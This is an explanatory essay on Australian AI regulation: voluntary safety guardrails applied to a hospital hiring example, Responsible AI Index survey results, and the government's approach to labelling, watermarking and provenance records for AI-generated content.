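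The government plans to include the safeguards in the legislation for its national AI standards. In July 2026, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said in *AI in Australia's interests* that they expected those standards to become law early in 2027. When the government announced the safeguards in November, it set no date for introducing the bill, and on 1 December Information Age still expected dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Important details therefore remain open, including how quickly companies must report an incident, how large the penalties will be, and which models count as frontier models.

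The government was dealing with more everyday harms separately. In July 2026 Ayres, Leigh and Charlton announced AI safety priorities. Fraser (2026) listed safety at work, risks to consumers, a second round of privacy reform and a framework for automated government decisions among them. Rules on AI at work might eventually protect the rejected nurse, but the priorities do not yet require the hospital or the software company to do anything.

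## The voluntary standard, labelling and watermarking

Under the January 2024 plan, the hospital in the hiring example got only voluntary advice on using AI safely. The Australian Government started with voluntary measures even though it reported that submitters broadly agreed voluntary commitments were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm.

### Why start with voluntary measures

A journalist asked Husic in January why the safety standard would not be mandatory. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources transcript, he replied that the risks of AI varied widely, and that the government could work with industry "quite quickly" on the lower ones, while mandatory guardrails would deal with threats to people's safety, work or legal position. This mostly answers the submitters, whose complaint about voluntary commitments concerned only harmful systems. At the September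 launch, Husic added that the standard would give businesses time to prepare for the binding rules.

The argument about speed was partly right. The standard came out almost eight months after the government promised it, on the same day as the proposals for mandatory guardrails. But businesses could use it immediately, and the guardrails never took effect. The argument about preparation held up less well because it assumed binding rules would follow, though firms that followed the advice may still have avoided some harm.

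Husic had also given a good argument against relying on voluntary measures. He recalled some of the biggest names in generative AI telling governments at Bletchley that companies could not be expected to regulate themselves. Companies answered to shareholders, he said, and would not act out of line with their competitors. Industry wanted standards to be "one in, all in". A voluntary standard can't guarantee that, since a company that pays for careful testing still has to compete with one that doesn't.

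### The ten voluntary guardrails

Businesses had told the government that they struggled to navigate a "plethora" of AI principles and frameworks and needed practical steps. The government promised that the National AI Centre would provide a single source of advice for businesses that develop, adopt or adapt AI.

The centre published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) on 5 September. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources sets out the standard's ten guardrails in *The 10 guardrails*, and the table applies them to the hospital.

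| Guardrail | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Name an owner for its use of AI, write a strategy and train staff |
| 2. Risk management | Assess how the hiring tool could harm applicants, and reassess as its use changes |
| 3. Data governance | Protect applicants' records and find out what data the tool learned from |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Decide what counts as fair enough before using the tool, then keep checking |
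| 5. Human control | Give a competent person the power to intervene |
| 6. Informing people | Tell applicants about the tool, and consider labelling AI-generated content |
| 7. Challenges | Let a rejected nurse contest the ranking |
| 8. Supply chain | Exchange information with the software company about limits, faults and bias |
| 9. Records | Keep an inventory of AI systems and test results that outsiders can check |
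| 10. Stakeholders | Consult the people the tool affects, and look for bias and barriers to access |

Conventus Law noted that these guardrails "mostly mirror" the mandatory set proposed the same day. The main difference in content is the tenth guardrail, where the mandatory set had conformity assessments, which certify that a system meets the rules, instead of stakeholder consultation. The department still warned organisations in the voluntary standard that they might one day need their records for such assessments.

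The mandatory guardrails would have bound both developers and deployers, but only for high-risk AI. Any organisation could adopt the voluntary guardrails, though the centre wrote the first version mainly for deployers. The software company therefore got less guidance than the hospital, even though it could do the most to fix a biased tool. To address this, the department advised deployers to put their expectations into contracts with suppliers. A large hospital could probably insist on this, but a small clinic buying the same product would have little bargaining power.

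The standard was also fairly complicated. Its first guardrail alone contains 21 numbered actions, which is a lot for a small firm that had asked for practical help.

### What the Responsible AI Index measured

Husic had some evidence that businesses needed help. He said at the launch that around 80% of them believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but less than a third followed best practice. In a release that day, *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, the government put the first figure at 78% and said the belief was correct in only 29% of cases. Jervis-Bardy, in *Industry Minister Ed Husic flags crackdown on 'risky' artificial intelligence*, reported that just 29% of businesses used AI safely and responsibly.

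Both figures are averages across eight items, not shares of businesses. They come from Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), an online survey of 413 people who make decisions about AI strategy. They answered in March and April 2024, and all worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. Their average agreement with eight favourable statements about their organisation's AI was 78%. The index matched each statement with an example of good practice, and average adoption of those eight practices was 29%.

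The matches are loose. For instance, 84% agreed that their AI systems complied with privacy and security regulations, while 31% had reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems. A firm that had found no vulnerabilities would have had none to report, and it could be right about its compliance. The survey is better evidence for the simpler claim that organisations had adopted, on average, only 12 of the 38 practices on the researchers' list. Even that average may be too high, because respondents were describing their own employers.

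Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 decision makers in April and May 2025, about seven months after the standard became available. *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) reports that about a third said their organisation had the standard in place, a respectable share for voluntary advice. But the average score for responsible practice was 43 out of 100, compared with 44 the year before. The share who told users about AI systems or AI-generated content rose from 35% to 38%, which could easily be chance. The scores are only roughly comparable because Fifth Quadrant had added practices to the list to match the standard. The survey gives little sign that practice improved overall, but it can't show that the standard failed.

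### The October 2025 rewrite

On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre published *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which the law firm Allens, in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), described as replacing the standard. According to the department's *Supporting safer AI adoption*, industry had wanted clearer and simpler advice. The National AI Centre reduced the ten guardrails to six practices:

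- decide who is accountable
- understand impacts and plan accordingly
- measure and manage risks
- share essential information
- test and monitor
- maintain human control

The centre's new guidance was still voluntary, but it was for developers as well as deployers, so the software company finally had guidance of its own. Record-keeping and the right to challenge a decision no longer had their own headings.

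### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

The government usually mentioned labelling and watermarking together, but they work differently. The National AI Centre's *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025) defines a label as visible text, such as "generated by AI". Anyone can read a label, but it is easy to remove. A watermark is part of the content itself, such as a faint overlay on an image or a hidden pattern that only special software can detect.

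A provenance record is information stored with a file about where the content came from and who edited it. The main industry standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It adds a cryptographic signature, so software can tell whether someone has altered the record. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, so the law firm Cowell Clarke advises businesses to keep original files (*Claude is watermarking AI-generated content*, 2026).

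A text watermark has to use the choice of words, because plain text has no pixels in which to hide a mark. In a simple version, software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, with a new division for every word. The model favours green words whenever several words would do. The result reads like ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green words.

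Suppose a passage has 200 words. Without a watermark, about half, or 100, should be green by chance. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically differs from 100, is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07. If the detector counts 140 green words, that count is (140 − 100) / 7.07, or about 5.7, standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked passages would score that high, so the passage is almost certainly watermarked.

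If someone replaces 50 scattered words, each replacement disturbs two checks, because a word also helps set the division for the next one. About 100 checks are now random and yield 50 green words, while the other 100 still yield 70. The total falls to 120, which is 2.8 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. A platform that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag about three in every thousand human-written passages of that length. A complete rewrite brings the expected count back to 100, so the watermark can no longer be detected.

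A model without a watermark produces about 100 green words, just as a human writer would, so the detector can find its own developer's mark but can't show that a text is free of AI. Short posts are also difficult because if 14 of 20 words are green, the share is the same 70%, but chance alone produces a result at least that high about 6% of the time.

Companies now use such marks widely. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 support watermarks in their text. Anthropic uses C2PA records for files. Its public file checker, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, can show that Claude may have made or processed a file, but not who created the underlying content, so a genuine photograph processed with Claude could carry a mark. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argued that Anthropic's policy was narrower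 than much of the news coverage suggested.

### Whether labels would stop disinformation

Husic wanted labels mainly because of disinformation. At Bletchley, people from industry and civil society had shown him how AI-generated material could spread on social media and might lead a government to respond to something false. He also mentioned that roughly half the world's population would have elections in 2024. In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Australia May Ask Tech Companies To Label Content Generated By AI*, he said people needed to know whether what they saw was real or AI-generated.

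In the summary of the interim response, the government said it was working with industry on options for labelling and watermarking AI-generated material in general, but in the formal list of actions it promised only to start work on the merits of doing so "in high-risk settings".

The narrower version does not fit Husic's fear of disinformation very well. The government's examples of high-risk AI included surgical robots, self-driving cars and recruitment software, but someone could make a fake video of a minister with an ordinary video tool and post it from an ordinary social media account. The government had not settled its definition of high risk, which could have included election material, but it was concentrating on legitimate uses of AI rather than deliberate deception. A label in a hospital might stop a doctor mistaking an AI-enhanced scan for the original, but that has little to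 do with disinformation.

In January, a journalist said people could easily avoid the marks by making their own models or finding ones from less scrupulous developers, and asked whether the rules would have to become mandatory. Husic agreed that some people would always have bad intentions, and said the government would make the response "more mandatory" if necessary.

A legal duty to mark AI output would help with only part of the problem. It could make the large companies mark what their products generate, which would catch people who use popular products and don't bother to remove the mark. It would do little about someone running a model that doesn't mark its output on their own computer. For those cases it may be more useful to prove that genuine content is genuine, for example by having cameras sign their pictures. The National AI Centre left the authentication of human-made content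 out of its guidance, though it acknowledged the subject was closely related.

The centre warned that if labelling became common, people might assume that anything without a label was made by a human. Voluntary labels could therefore make it easier to deceive people by leaving the label off AI-generated content.

In September 2024 another journalist asked Husic whether labelling should be mandatory for all AI-generated content. He saw some value in labels but called the idea "tricky", because businesses using AI for low-risk work would ask why they had to label everything. This is a reasonable objection to visible labels, which people would soon ignore if every spell-checked email carried one, but a weaker one to hidden watermarks, which a developer can build into a model without any work by each business.

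The government could also have decided what to label based on the content instead of the setting. The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach. Organisations that use AI professionally may have to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Such a rule could cover a political party's fake video of a minister without affecting the spell-checked email.

### Guidance and rules since 2024

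The National AI Centre published its detailed guidance on AI-generated content on 28 November 2025, according to MLex's *Label, watermark AI-generated content, Australian government tells businesses* (2025). The centre advised businesses to consider how much AI had contributed to the content and how much harm the content could do. Using AI to correct the grammar of a casual email might need no disclosure. A journalist who used AI to improve an article might add a label. A business that used AI to change the language a well-known person spoke in an online video might need a label, a watermark and a provenance record.

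This advice covers AI-generated content generally, so it is closer to the summary of the interim response than to the formal action. But it is voluntary advice for businesses, and the government kept it voluntary in the National AI Plan the following month, as Information Age reported in *National AI plan takes light touch regulatory approach*. The government was stricter with its own agencies, which must apply visual watermarks and metadata to generated media under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 8*, part of a technical standard for government AI.

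The binding rules for companies are narrower. One of the online safety standards that took effect in December 2024 requires generative AI services at risk of producing material such as child sexual abuse images to have ways of distinguishing their output. A separate code requires search engines to tell users when they are interacting with AI-generated material. In 2024 Parliament also strengthened the criminal law on sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. Husic cited this as proof that the government would act against harmful content. For disinformation, the government still relied on a voluntary industry code after it withdrew its misinformation bill.

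Australians are now getting some watermarks because of European law. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to make certain output detectable by machine, and all providers must comply by 2 December. Cowell Clarke counted 82 signatories to the part of the EU's voluntary code that covers this duty, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, and it marks output from supported models wherever people use them.

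Australia had no general requirement to watermark AI-generated content as of late August 2026, according to Cowell Clarke. The firm noted that consumer law already prohibits misleading conduct, whether or not a business uses AI. But that law applies only to conduct in trade or commerce, so it would rarely cover an anonymous political fake.
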